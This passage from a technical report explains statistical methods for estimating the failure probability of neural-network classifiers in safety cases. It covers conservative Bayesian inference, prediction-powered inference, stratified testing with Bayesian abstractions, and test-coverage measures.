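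For the sparse data, the test error is almost ten times the estimated λ, even though the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ if the test points come from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the network is robust. Chance could account for part of the gap if the test set was small. But the network misclassified only 0.37% of the training points, so cells around those points would show few errors, and the vote in empty cells could hide errors elsewhere. The gap is much smaller for the dense data, which is consistent with this explanation.

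### Adapting the method to images

A grid of cells is impossible for images. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so even splitting each pixel's range in two would produce 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Dong and colleagues therefore make three changes.

The program estimates the profile by fitting its bell curves to compressed versions of the images. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them, reduces each MNIST image to 8 numbers. It reduces each image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, to 16 numbers.

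The program then reconstructs an image from each set of compressed numbers and treats a small neighbourhood around that image as a cell, rather than covering the whole input space. The radius is 0.300 for MNIST, where the estimated separation distance r is 0.369, and 0.100 for CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106. The program checks only a random sample of k neighbourhoods and averages their error rates, weighting each in proportion to the profile's estimated density there.

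Errors inside a neighbourhood may be extremely rare, so random sampling could miss them. The third change is to use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, can be the product of six conditional probabilities of one in ten. The program can estimate each conditional probability from a modest number of samples, whereas simple random sampling would need millions to estimate the overall probability.

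The adapted method does not cover inputs far from the images in the dataset. It also seems to count the profile twice, because the program picks neighbourhoods at random from the dataset, where common kinds of image come up more often, and then gives those kinds more weight. Suppose 90 photographs show clear days and 10 show low sun, with error rates of 0.001 and 0.040, and both groups occupy equally large regions of the compressed space. The overall error rate is 0.0049. But the clear-day photographs are nine times as dense, so each gets nine times the weight of a low-sun photograph, and the weighted average is only about 0.0015. The weights would be right if the neighbourhoods were spread evenly over the space, as the cells of the square were.

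The uncertainty calculation is also narrower, because it accounts for the effect of sampling only k neighbourhoods but treats errors in the estimated profile and in each neighbourhood's error rate as negligible.

### Results for images and robots

Dong and colleagues tested two networks on each image dataset. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which also uses perturbed images chosen to fool the network.

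| Dataset and training | Error on test set | Seconds per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.43 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 6.74 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 6.74 |

They plot the estimates of λ against the number of sampled neighbourhoods but do not state final values. With ordinary training, the unweighted average error over neighbourhoods was higher than the test error on both datasets. On MNIST, weighting by the profile brought the estimate far below this average, but the upper bound stayed loose because a few neighbourhoods had most of the weight. The CIFAR-10 weights were more even, so the weighted estimate was closer to the unweighted average.

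Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ on both datasets, although the test error on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. The estimate is based on errors on random perturbations of reconstructed images, so it can improve while performance on real images gets worse. A classifier used on ordinary photographs might well fail more often after such training.

The underwater vehicle was a simulated robot that inspects equipment in a tank. Its network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. Dong and colleagues compressed colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 values each, to 8 numbers and used neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.06. They removed images that showed several objects. They again report the estimates of λ only as curves, and adversarial training again lowered the estimates. On a physical ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of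 traffic sign, adversarial training reduced the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that it may have made this network less reliable.

These experiments show that the calculation can run on realistic images. Checking the predicted λ would require comparing it with the errors in a large labelled sample from actual operation. Dong and colleagues list learning the profile from sparse data, finding true labels and sampling neighbourhoods fairly as unsolved problems. But they doubt that any equally rigorous model for learned components makes weaker assumptions.

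### Conservative Bayesian inference

Direct testing does not use what the assessor already knew. Bayesian inference can, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of λ before the tests. An assessor can rarely justify that much detail. Zhao and colleagues warn that even a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

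In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only the statements that the evidence supports. The method then gives the result for the least favourable prior compatible with those statements.

Suppose the assessor can justify only a probability θ that the failure probability λ is at most ε, and wants to claim that λ is at most p, where p > ε. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each value of λ by (1 − λ)^n, the chance that a component with that value would pass all n tests. Let A be the sum of these products for values up to p, and B the sum for values above p. The confidence in the claim is A / (A + B), which is lowest when A is as small and B as large as possible.

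The probability θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. In that range (1 − λ)^n is smallest at ε, so the worst prior puts all of θ there, and A is θ(1 − ε)^n. The other 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above p. It also puts it as close to p as possible, where (1 − λ)^n is largest, and B approaches (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n. The worst-case confidence is therefore

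θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove a more general theorem that reduces to this formula when there are no failures.

Let ε be 0.0001, p be 0.001, n be 1,000 and θ be 0.9. Then (1 − ε)^n is 0.905 and (1 − p)^n is 0.368, so the worst-case confidence is 0.8143 / (0.8143 + 0.0368) = 0.957.

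| Prior confidence θ | Confidence after 1,000 tests | Failure-free tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 5,710 |

Direct testing needs 2,995 failure-free tests for a 95% bound of 0.001. Although 95% means something different in each method, the comparison shows that a weak prior saves no tests. In this example, conservative Bayesian inference needs fewer tests than direct testing only if θ is above about 0.56. With strong prior evidence, such as 90% confidence that λ is at most one in 100,000, an assessor needs about 8,300 failure-free tests instead of 30,000 for the traffic-light component's target of one in 10,000.

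If p equals ε, the two powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at θ, however many tests the component passes. The worst prior then puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above ε, and no number of failure-free tests can distinguish that value from ε. To gain confidence from testing, the assessor has to claim a weaker bound than the prior's ε.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

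The savings depend on θ, so the safety case has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues propose building it from evidence of how well the network generalises to inputs outside its training data. They split the error probability in use into three parts. The Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, for example because people disagree about the correct label. The approximation error is the gap in error probability between that classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture. The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the trained network.

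Better data preparation, architecture and training reduce different parts of the total error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good evidence from all these stages might justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are both zero, leaving only the Bayes error. They compare this to engineers' occasional confidence that conventional software is completely correct. But they describe quantifying the effect of most development activities as an open challenge, and expect assessors to rely on expert judgement and experience with similar networks.

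Their worked example uses proofs of local robustness. In a simple case, all possible inputs lie along a line and are equally likely. A verification program proves that the network gives the same label throughout a short stretch around each known input. If these stretches cover all but a share ε of the line, and the network labels each known input correctly, then λ is at most ε. The assessor assigns a probability 1 − θ to the possibility that the verification program has a bug or the true label changes within a stretch. The prior is then that λ is at most ε with probability θ.

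The example does not carry over to images. A neighbourhood that spans 90% of the range of every pixel in an MNIST image contains 0.9^784 of the pixel space, or about one part in 10^36. If every image were equally likely, ε would be practically 1. A useful bound would need evidence for a profile that puts nearly all its probability inside the verified neighbourhoods.

Dong and colleagues present their cell-based model as another source of prior knowledge. For example, if an assessor is 80% sure that all of the model's assumptions hold, a 97.5% bound from the model gives θ of about 0.78. But the model's bound then becomes ε, and later tests can only support claims weaker than that bound. The later tests must be new, or the same evidence would be counted twice.

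### What a failure does to the claim

Under the prior used so far, a single failed test reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. The worst prior can put all of θ at λ = 0, where failure is impossible, so observing a failure leaves the claim with zero probability.

To prevent this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit on λ as well. Such a limit is plausible for image recognition because Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which all the detectors left persistent errors. Suppose the traffic-light assessor can argue that λ is at least 0.00001, with θ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before. One failure in 1,000 tests then lowers the worst-case confidence that λ is at most 0.001 from 95.7% to 19%. Getting back to 95% takes about 5,400 tests in total, including the failed one.

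In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a more general version of the problem. The assessor can divide the possible values of λ into any number of ranges and give each a probability, and the test record may contain any number of failures. For every such case, they find the least favourable prior for the probability that the software will handle the next m inputs without a failure. If the record contains a failure and the assessor uses fewer than three ranges, the worst-case probability is always zero.

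They compare the results with those from a uniform prior. The target in the figures below is a 99.01% chance of handling the next 46 inputs correctly. The conservative assessor assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of λ, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001.

| Failures in testing | Total tests, uniform prior | Total tests, worst compatible prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
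| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

If no test fails, the conservative assessor needs ten times as many tests as the other, even though both assign the same probability to each range. The uniform prior spreads its probability evenly from 0.0001 to 1, and a few thousand successful tests rule out nearly all of that range. The least favourable prior puts 99.99% of the probability at about 0.00024, which takes many more tests to rule out. With other targets and boundaries, the number of tests needed without failures ranges from about 39,000 to 52,000.

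After a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. This matters for neural networks because the usual fix, retraining, can change the network's response to any input.

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 work also accounts for the type of failure. A safety monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the assessor has a lower limit on the total failure probability but not on each type separately, one possible prior is that a reliable monitor never misses a danger and its few failures are all false alarms. Under that prior, a single missed danger means the monitor isn't reliable. They prove that the worst-case confidence then falls to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.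 If the record shows only that some failure occurred, the calculation can't make this distinction, and the calculated confidence recovers. An assessor who tries to be careful with such a record can therefore reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

They also relax the assumption that successive inputs are independent. In one example, an assessor with some doubt about independence wants to show that the failure probability is below 0.01. As successes accumulate, the worst-case confidence in this target rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run without failures could mean only that the vehicle has stayed in easy conditions. Video frames from a single drive can be dependent in this way.

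### When the profile is uncertain

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the operational profile is known, because it treats every test as a random draw from that profile, but in practice the profile may be uncertain. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine inputs of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. The evaluation used made-up mixes because nobody had measured how people use the model for these tasks.

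*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about how often different kinds of input occur in systems that combine several language models. The assessor divides the inputs into groups, estimates a failure probability for each group, and counts how often each group appears in a log of past use. A short log leaves the true shares uncertain, so the method uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share. In the model's standard form, if mₖ of M logged inputs belong to group k, that group's share lies between mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s). The assessor chooses the constant s, often 1 or 2, and a larger value gives wider ranges.

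For the evening delivery van, suppose a log of 20 photographs contains 8 from clear days, 9 from night and 3 with low sun, the same proportions as before. With s = 2, the share of low sun is between 14% and 23%. If the error rate in each condition is known, λ is between 0.0080 and 0.0115. A log of 2,000 photographs in the same proportions narrows this to between 0.00864 and 0.00868. This part of the uncertainty is relatively easy to reduce because the log only has to record the conditions in each photograph, not whether the classifier was correct.

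The groups must be well chosen because the method assumes that inputs in the same group are interchangeable in difficulty. For language models, the suggested grouping features include the type of task and the available evidence. For an image classifier, inputs could be grouped by the feature intervals of a Bayesian abstraction.

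## What could the abstraction add to a reliability estimate?

An assessor could try to substitute a Bayesian abstraction for the network, group the test images by the abstraction's feature intervals, or treat results from the abstraction as prior knowledge about λ. The derivations and worked figures below are new applications of standard statistics to the abstraction and have not been tested on real networks.

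### Using the abstraction in place of the network

If the abstraction has a node for the label, it can classify an image from the intervals of its hidden features. Let λ_B be the probability that the abstraction mislabels the next input, and d the probability that it disagrees with the network. Suppose the network mislabels an input. Either the abstraction mislabels it too, or the abstraction gives the correct label and so disagrees with the network. Every network error is therefore an abstraction error, a disagreement or both, which means that

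λ ≤ λ_B + d

The bound holds even if the two models tend to fail on the same images. They probably do, because the abstraction takes its features from the network's own layers.

An operator can measure d by running both models on unlabelled recordings and comparing their answers. If the models agree on all of 300,000 images drawn independently from the operational profile, the 95% upper bound on d is about 0.00001. But estimating λ_B requires labels, and an assessor who has labelled images can run the network on them and estimate λ directly. Estimating λ from λ_B and d would save work only if someone had an easier way to establish λ_B. Checking the abstraction's tables would not establish it, because they contain no true labels.

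The bound is also weak if the abstraction is less accurate than the network, as seems likely for a model that keeps only a few features. Whenever the abstraction is wrong, the network either is wrong too or disagrees with it, so d is at least λ_B − λ. The bound, λ_B + d, is therefore at least 2λ_B − λ. For a network with a λ of 0.002 and an abstraction with a λ_B of 0.03, the bound is at least 0.058, or 29 times the true value. The bound could support the traffic-light component's target of one in 10,000 only if the abstraction itself made fewer than one error in 10,000 images.

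High agreement is also not reassuring by itself. If a component always output "green", an abstraction of it would copy it perfectly, so d would be zero, but λ_B would be the share of lights that are not green.

### Correcting the abstraction with labelled images

A model can be useful in an estimate even if it is not accurate enough to replace the network. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. Its examples come from sciences such as astronomy and ecology, but the method can estimate any average, including λ, which is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the network fails and 0 when it does not.

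The assessor needs a model that predicts the probability of failure for each image. It makes predictions for a large unlabelled set and for a small labelled set. The estimate of λ is

(average prediction on the unlabelled set) − (average of prediction minus actual result on the labelled set)

Suppose the average predicted probability of misclassification is 0.0015 on 200,000 unlabelled photographs and 0.0014 on 10,000 labelled ones. The network misclassifies 23 of the labelled photographs, a rate of 0.0023. The predictions for the labelled photographs are too low by 0.0009 on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.0015 + 0.0009 = 0.0024.

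The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the prediction errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

where n is the number of labelled images and N the number of unlabelled ones. If N is very large, only the first term matters. The interval is then narrower than one from the labelled images alone if the prediction errors vary less than the failures themselves.

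*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for the original method. The labelled and unlabelled images must come from the same population, so an operator could not label only the photographs that drivers had complained about. The predictor's training data must not overlap with the images used in the estimate. In the paper's experiment with house prices, reusing that training data produced intervals that were too narrow. Using the neural network's own training images as the labelled set would make the estimated failure rate too low, because the network seldom fails on them. The third condition, that every image has the information needed for a prediction, is easy to meet here because the assessor can run the network on any recording.

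Failure predictions have to be derived from the abstraction, and the simplest rule is to predict a failure whenever it disagrees with the network. Suppose λ is 0.00235, the two models disagree on 3% of images, and the network is wrong in 5% of those disagreements. The variance of the prediction errors is then about 0.0286, compared with 0.0023 for the failures themselves, so the method would need about 12 times as many labels as ordinary random testing. Disagreement helps only if the network is wrong in roughly half of the disagreements or more, and an abstraction that is much less accurate than the network will usually be the one that is wrong.

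Later versions of the method limit the damage from poor predictions. *PPI++* (2023) gives the predictions a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses it from the data, so useless predictions get little weight. With few labels, even this version can give a worse estimate than the labels alone. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data with n labels, the predictions help only if their correlation with the true outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.07 for 200 labels. Failures are not normally distributed, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

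A better predictor would record how often the network fails in each combination of feature intervals, but measuring those rates uses up labelled images. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reduces this loss by training predictors on different parts of the labelled data and using each one only on the part it has not seen. In its experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than setting aside half of the labelled data for training.

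Even so, rare failures are hard to predict well enough to greatly reduce the number of labels needed. To halve that number, the abstraction would have to place all the network's failures in one small group of images in which the network fails half the time. If the group's failure rate were only 10%, the number of labels would fall by about 10%.

### Dividing the inputs into strata

The assessor can save more by choosing which images to label. A stratum is a group of inputs that fall in the same feature intervals. Every input belongs to exactly one stratum, so λ is exactly

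λ = Σ P(stratum) × (failure rate in the stratum)

This has the same form as the sum over small cells of the input space, but here people label real images from each stratum, so images in the same stratum can have different true labels. The operator can measure each stratum's share from unlabelled recordings. The invented example below has three strata and a budget for 10,000 labels.

| Stratum | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution to λ | Labels, proportional | Labels, optimal |
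|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 9,000 | 6,273 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 | 900 | 2,792 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00100 | 100 | 935 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00235 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For a simple random sample, the standard error, which measures the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(0.00235 × 0.99765 / 10,000), or about 0.00048. Neyman allocation, the optimal rule, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a failure rate r. The three products are 0.0201, 0.0090 and 0.0030, and dividing their sum, 0.0321, by √10,000 gives a standard error of 0.00032. Optimal allocation would require about 4,400 labels to match the precision of random sampling with 10,000.

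Nearly all of this gain comes from allocating more of the labels to strata where failures are common. If the assessor samples each stratum in proportion to its share, the standard error is still about 0.00047. Prediction-powered inference on a random sample would do no better, even if it used each stratum's true failure rate as its prediction.

The calculation uses the abstraction's features and intervals but not its arrows or probability tables. The assessor could obtain a stratum's share by multiplying table entries, but the abstraction's independence assumptions can distort that product, so counting the recordings in each stratum is safer. With three layers, three features per layer and five intervals per feature, the full abstraction has 5⁹ combinations, or nearly two million, which is too many to use as strata. Using only the last layer leaves 125 strata, so 10,000 labels would average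 80 per stratum.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, describe a trade-off in how finely to divide the images into strata. The total variance of the results is the average variance within strata plus the variance between the strata's failure rates. Finer strata can explain more of the variance, but a small sample then represents each one less well. If all the strata have the same failure rate, dividing the images does not improve the estimate. This could happen with a Bayesian abstraction, because its features need not separate failures from successes.

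A poor allocation of labels can make a stratified estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample. The optimal allocation depends on the failure rates the tests are meant to measure, so the assessor has to guess them or run a pilot test. Suppose the assessor trusts the common stratum too much and gives it only 2,000 labels, with 4,000 for each of the others. If the common stratum's failure rate is 0.002 instead of 0.0005, the standard error is 0.00091, compared with 0.00061 for a simple random sample of the same size.

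Unequal allocation also weakens a claim based on failure-free testing. If a random sample of 10,000 images produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on λ is 0.0003. Under the optimal allocation from the table, the common stratum holds 90% of the inputs but receives only 63% of the labels. A network whose failures all lie in that stratum could therefore have a λ of 0.00043 and still have a 5% chance of passing every test. Stratification is thus most useful when the network fails often enough for the assessor to estimate its failure rates, and less useful when the assessor hopes to see no failures.

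### When the operational profile changes

Strata also let an assessor adjust an estimate to a new profile without collecting new labels. Suppose the vehicle moves to a region where the rare stratum doubles from 1% to 2% of inputs and the common one falls to 89%. The new estimate is

λ = 0.89 × 0.0005 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.003345

The estimate is more precise if the original labels were concentrated on difficult images. With the optimal allocation for the old profile, the new standard error is about 0.00036. With proportional allocation it is about 0.00070, mainly because only 100 labels came from the rare stratum, which now contributes more than half of λ.

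Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each stratum stays the same. This may not hold, because images in the same stratum have similar hidden features but can differ in many other ways. In the new region, more of the images in the common stratum might show a type of lamp that the network often misreads. If that raised the stratum's failure rate from 0.0005 to 0.002, λ would be 0.00468 instead of 0.003345, and the shares would not reflect the increase. Labelling a modest sample of new images from each stratum could reveal a large change, but confirming that the common stratum's rate is still as low as 0.0005 would take about 6,000 failure-free tests in that stratum alone.

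### How many labels hidden layers have saved

Li and colleagues provide the closest published evidence on using hidden layers in this way. They divided the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 equal intervals. They then used a program to choose a sample of images spread over those intervals in nearly the same proportions as the full unlabelled set. People labelled the chosen images, and the network's accuracy on them served as the estimate.

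In 20 experiments with digit classifiers, steering networks and large image classifiers, the variance of the estimate was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of random sampling. On average, the method needed about half as many labels for the same precision. For digit classifiers with accuracies of 93.1%, 96.8% and 98.7%, the reduction in labels was 41%, 35% and 29% respectively. That trend is discouraging for safety-critical components, which need far higher accuracy. The main experiments used samples of only 35 to 180 images. For the large image classifiers, the standard deviation of the estimate was still a little over 2 percentage points with 180 labels.

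Li and colleagues also tried strata based on the network's confidence, defined as the largest number in its output. They put 80% of the images in a high-confidence stratum but took only 20% of the labels from it. With normal training data, this reduced the variance to between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of random sampling. They then trained networks on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 0 and 8, had been swapped. These networks made confident mistakes, and the high-confidence stratum received too few labels to measure them, so the variance rose to about three to four times that of random sampling. The method based on hidden neurons still reduced the number of labels needed in those tests.

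Later comparisons were less favourable to it. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduced DeepEST, which deliberately looks for failures. After a random first image, it usually picks images on which the network seems likely to fail, based on the network's confidence, the image's distance from the training images in the last activation layer, or both. It picks the rest at random. Because failures are overrepresented in the sample, DeepEST weights each result according to how likely the image was to be selected.

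Guerriero and colleagues gave each method 200 labels and repeated the test 30 times. The table shows each method's precision relative to random sampling, where a value above 1 is an improvement. It also shows the average number of failures found by random sampling and by the DeepEST variant that combines confidence and distance.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Li and colleagues' method | DeepEST | Failures, random | Failures, DeepEST |
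|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 0.89 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.48 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 24.1 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 1.05 | 2.8 | 37.9 | 70.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 12.6 | 24.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 57.3 | 108.7 |

The method of Li and colleagues clearly beat random sampling for only one of the five networks. With 30 repetitions, chance could easily account for the smaller differences. DeepEST was much more precise than random sampling for both digit classifiers, but worse for both VGG16 networks. It found more failures in every case, which helps developers even if the estimate of λ is no better. Guerriero and colleagues also varied the number of labels for the most and the least accurate of these networks. Random sampling and the method of Li and colleagues both overestimated accuracy in most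 cases, which is more dangerous in a safety case than underestimating it.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 strategies for selecting test cases on 17 language models trained to classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Measures based on hidden layers were more robust for estimating accuracy, while measures of the model's uncertainty were better at finding failures early. The finding about hidden layers gives some support to strata based on hidden features, but results varied considerably between tasks and models, the models' accuracies ranged from 42% to 99%, and the comparison left out the method of Li and colleagues.

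*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of selecting test inputs on images, text and Android apps, including cases where half of the test inputs came from a shifted distribution. Methods that choose a diverse set of inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it, including DeepEST and the method of Li and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues describe the estimate as the accuracy on the selected inputs and mention no correction for unequal selection. Without that correction, DeepEST's estimates would be too pessimistic by design. Choosing the most diverse inputs has a different drawback for a safety case, because the usual formulas for a confidence bound require random selection.

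None of these studies used the feature intervals of a Bayesian abstraction. An abstraction would be worth building for this purpose only if it reduced the number of labels needed by more than the network's confidence does, which is already available, or worked better when that confidence is misleading.

### Strata with no data and strata with mixed labels

Some strata will contain no labelled images. The cautious option is to assume that the network always fails in them, which adds their entire share of inputs to λ. If such strata make up 0.1% of inputs, they add 0.001, which is ten times the traffic-light target.

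Other strata may not appear in the recordings, so even their share of future inputs is unknown. The standard Good–Turing method estimates their combined share by dividing the number of strata seen exactly once by the number of recordings. If 40 strata appear exactly once in 100,000 independent recordings, about 0.04% of future inputs will fall in strata that have not appeared yet. Assuming failure on all of these inputs adds 0.0004 to λ.

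Collecting more recordings or merging rare strata with their neighbours reduces this problem. Merging is safe if the assessor does it before seeing the test results and then samples at random from the whole merged stratum. Applying a neighbour's measured failure rate to an untested stratum is riskier, because it assumes that the network performs equally well in both.

A stratum can also be tested too little because its early results look good. Asgari and colleagues include a method that assigns each new test to the stratum where it should reduce the estimated variance most. If the first few tests in a stratum produce no failures, its estimated variance is zero, and the published rule then ranks any stratum that has had a failure above it. In the example above, the common stratum has a 90% chance of producing no failures in its first 200 tests, although it contributes almost a fifth of λ.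 A minimum number of tests for each stratum would prevent this.

Berthier and colleagues divide features without using the labels, so red and green lights can fall in the same stratum. This does not bias a stratified estimate if people label every sampled image. But assigning one true label to the whole stratum, as Dong and colleagues do for their small cells, would bias the estimate. Suppose a stratum contains 95% red lights and 5% green ones, and the network labels them all red. An assessor who took red as the true label for the whole stratum would estimate a failure rate of zero instead of 5%.

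This kind of mixing is likely to occur where the network fails. When a network misreads a green light as red, its later layers have probably given that image values typical of red lights, so the image falls in a stratum with many real red lights. A minimum distance between inputs with different labels can keep small cells from mixing labels, but it can't guarantee this for strata based on hidden features, since two very different images can have the same feature values.

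To reduce mixing, the assessor could also divide the images by the network's output label, which requires no human labelling. This would separate images classified as red from those classified as green, but not real red lights from green ones misread as red. Another option is to use a separate labelled set to choose features and boundaries that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The assessor would have to keep those images out of the final estimate.

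### Abstraction results as prior knowledge

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a probability θ that λ is at most ε. According to Salako and Muhammad, evidence for this belief can include long successful operation elsewhere, the reuse of carefully analysed code and the quality of the development process.

A result from the abstraction cannot limit λ by itself if it doesn't involve the true labels. Two examples would be finding that the abstraction agrees with the network on 99.9% of images, or that the test images reach every feature interval.

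Such a result could justify a value of θ if past cases supported it. Researchers would need to collect networks that had achieved the same result and resembled the one under assessment in architecture, training and use, and find out how many had a λ of at most ε. They could not leave out networks whose λ exceeded ε. To support a θ of 0.9 with 95% confidence, they would need 29 such networks, all with a λ of at most ε, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If ε were one in 10,000, confirming each network's λ by direct testing would take about 30,000 labelled images without an error. The networks could share a test set, but an unrepresentative set would then affect all 29 results.

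A stratified estimate from an earlier deployment is a more practical source. In the reweighted example, λ was 0.003345 with a standard error of 0.00036, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.0041. If the assessor is 90% sure that the strata's failure rates carry over to the new region, θ is about 0.88 for an ε of 0.0041. This confidence comes from 10,000 labelled images and whatever evidence supports the transfer, while the abstraction contributes only the grouping into strata.

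*FAB-PPI* (2025) offers a less risky way to use a belief about the abstraction. In this version of prediction-powered inference, the assessor supplies a prior for how far the predictions are off. An assessor who had seen an abstraction predict failures well on earlier networks could express this in the prior. The interval for λ tends to be shorter if the predictions are good, and it keeps its stated coverage whatever prior the assessor chooses. In conservative Bayesian inference, by contrast, an unjustified θ leads directly to unjustified confidence in the claim.

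## Does covering the learned features show that testing was adequate?

Coverage is a measure of how much of a system the tests have exercised. For ordinary software, it might be the share of a program's lines that ran during testing. A line that never ran could contain any fault. Berthier and colleagues apply the idea to the Bayesian abstraction by checking which feature intervals a set of test images reaches. A gap in coverage is a reason to test more, but a safety case would also need evidence on whether high coverage justifies trusting the network.

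### Two measures of coverage

To measure coverage, an engineer recomputes the abstraction's probability tables from the test images. Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals whose probability is at least a small threshold ε, averaged over all features.

Dependence coverage applies the same threshold, ε, to the conditional probability tables. It is the share of entries covered in each table, averaged over all features that have parents. An entry is covered if it is at least ε or if the child's own interval has a probability below ε, so an interval that no test reaches lowers feature coverage but not dependence coverage.

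Berthier and colleagues give an example with three layers, two features per layer and two intervals per feature. In the last layer, one feature's intervals have probabilities of about 0.725 and 0.275, and the other's have 0.4 and 0.6. If the intervals in the earlier layers also have probabilities well above zero, the tests have reached all 12 intervals and feature coverage is 1. Four features have parents, and each of their tables has 2 × 4 = 8 entries. Both tables in the last layer contain one zero, so dependence coverage is

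¼ × (8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8) = 15/16

The tests reached every interval but missed two of the 32 combinations of a child's interval with its parents' intervals. Berthier and colleagues multiply the two measures to get a combined score, which is also 15/16.

Alshareef sets ε to 0.00000001, so a single image is enough to cover an interval. The three strata used earlier to estimate λ had failure rates of 0.0005, 0.01 and 0.10. Testing one image from each would cover all three strata but have an 89% chance of revealing no failures.

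In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a coverage score should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They criticise NLC, a leading measure based on how much neurons' values vary. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises more of the neuron's behaviour. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests.

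Feature coverage with a tiny ε meets all three conditions, but dependence coverage can fall when a test is added. Suppose the tests in the six-feature example cover everything except one interval in the last layer. The four entries for that interval count as covered, so dependence coverage is 1. A new test then reaches the interval with one combination of parent intervals. The other three entries no longer count as covered, so dependence coverage falls to 29/32 (0.906). The combined score also falls, from 0.917 to 0.906, even though the test set has improved.

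### How DeepConcolic creates a test

Berthier and colleagues extended DeepConcolic to create images for intervals that the existing tests miss. The program starts with a random set of images that the network classifies correctly and uses them to fill the abstraction's tables. It then repeats five steps:

1. Find an interval or table entry whose probability is below ε.
2. Choose the existing test image whose feature value is closest to an edge of the target interval.
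3. Search for an image that falls in the interval and differs as little as possible from the chosen one.
4. Keep the new image if it is close enough to the original that it should have the same true label. If the network labels it differently, record it as an adversarial example.
5. Refill the tables to include the new image.

Step 3 searches by solving a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear conditions. The unknowns are the pixels and the values of all neurons up to the target layer. The conditions describe the network's calculations and require the feature value to lie in the target interval. The solver minimises the largest change to any pixel.

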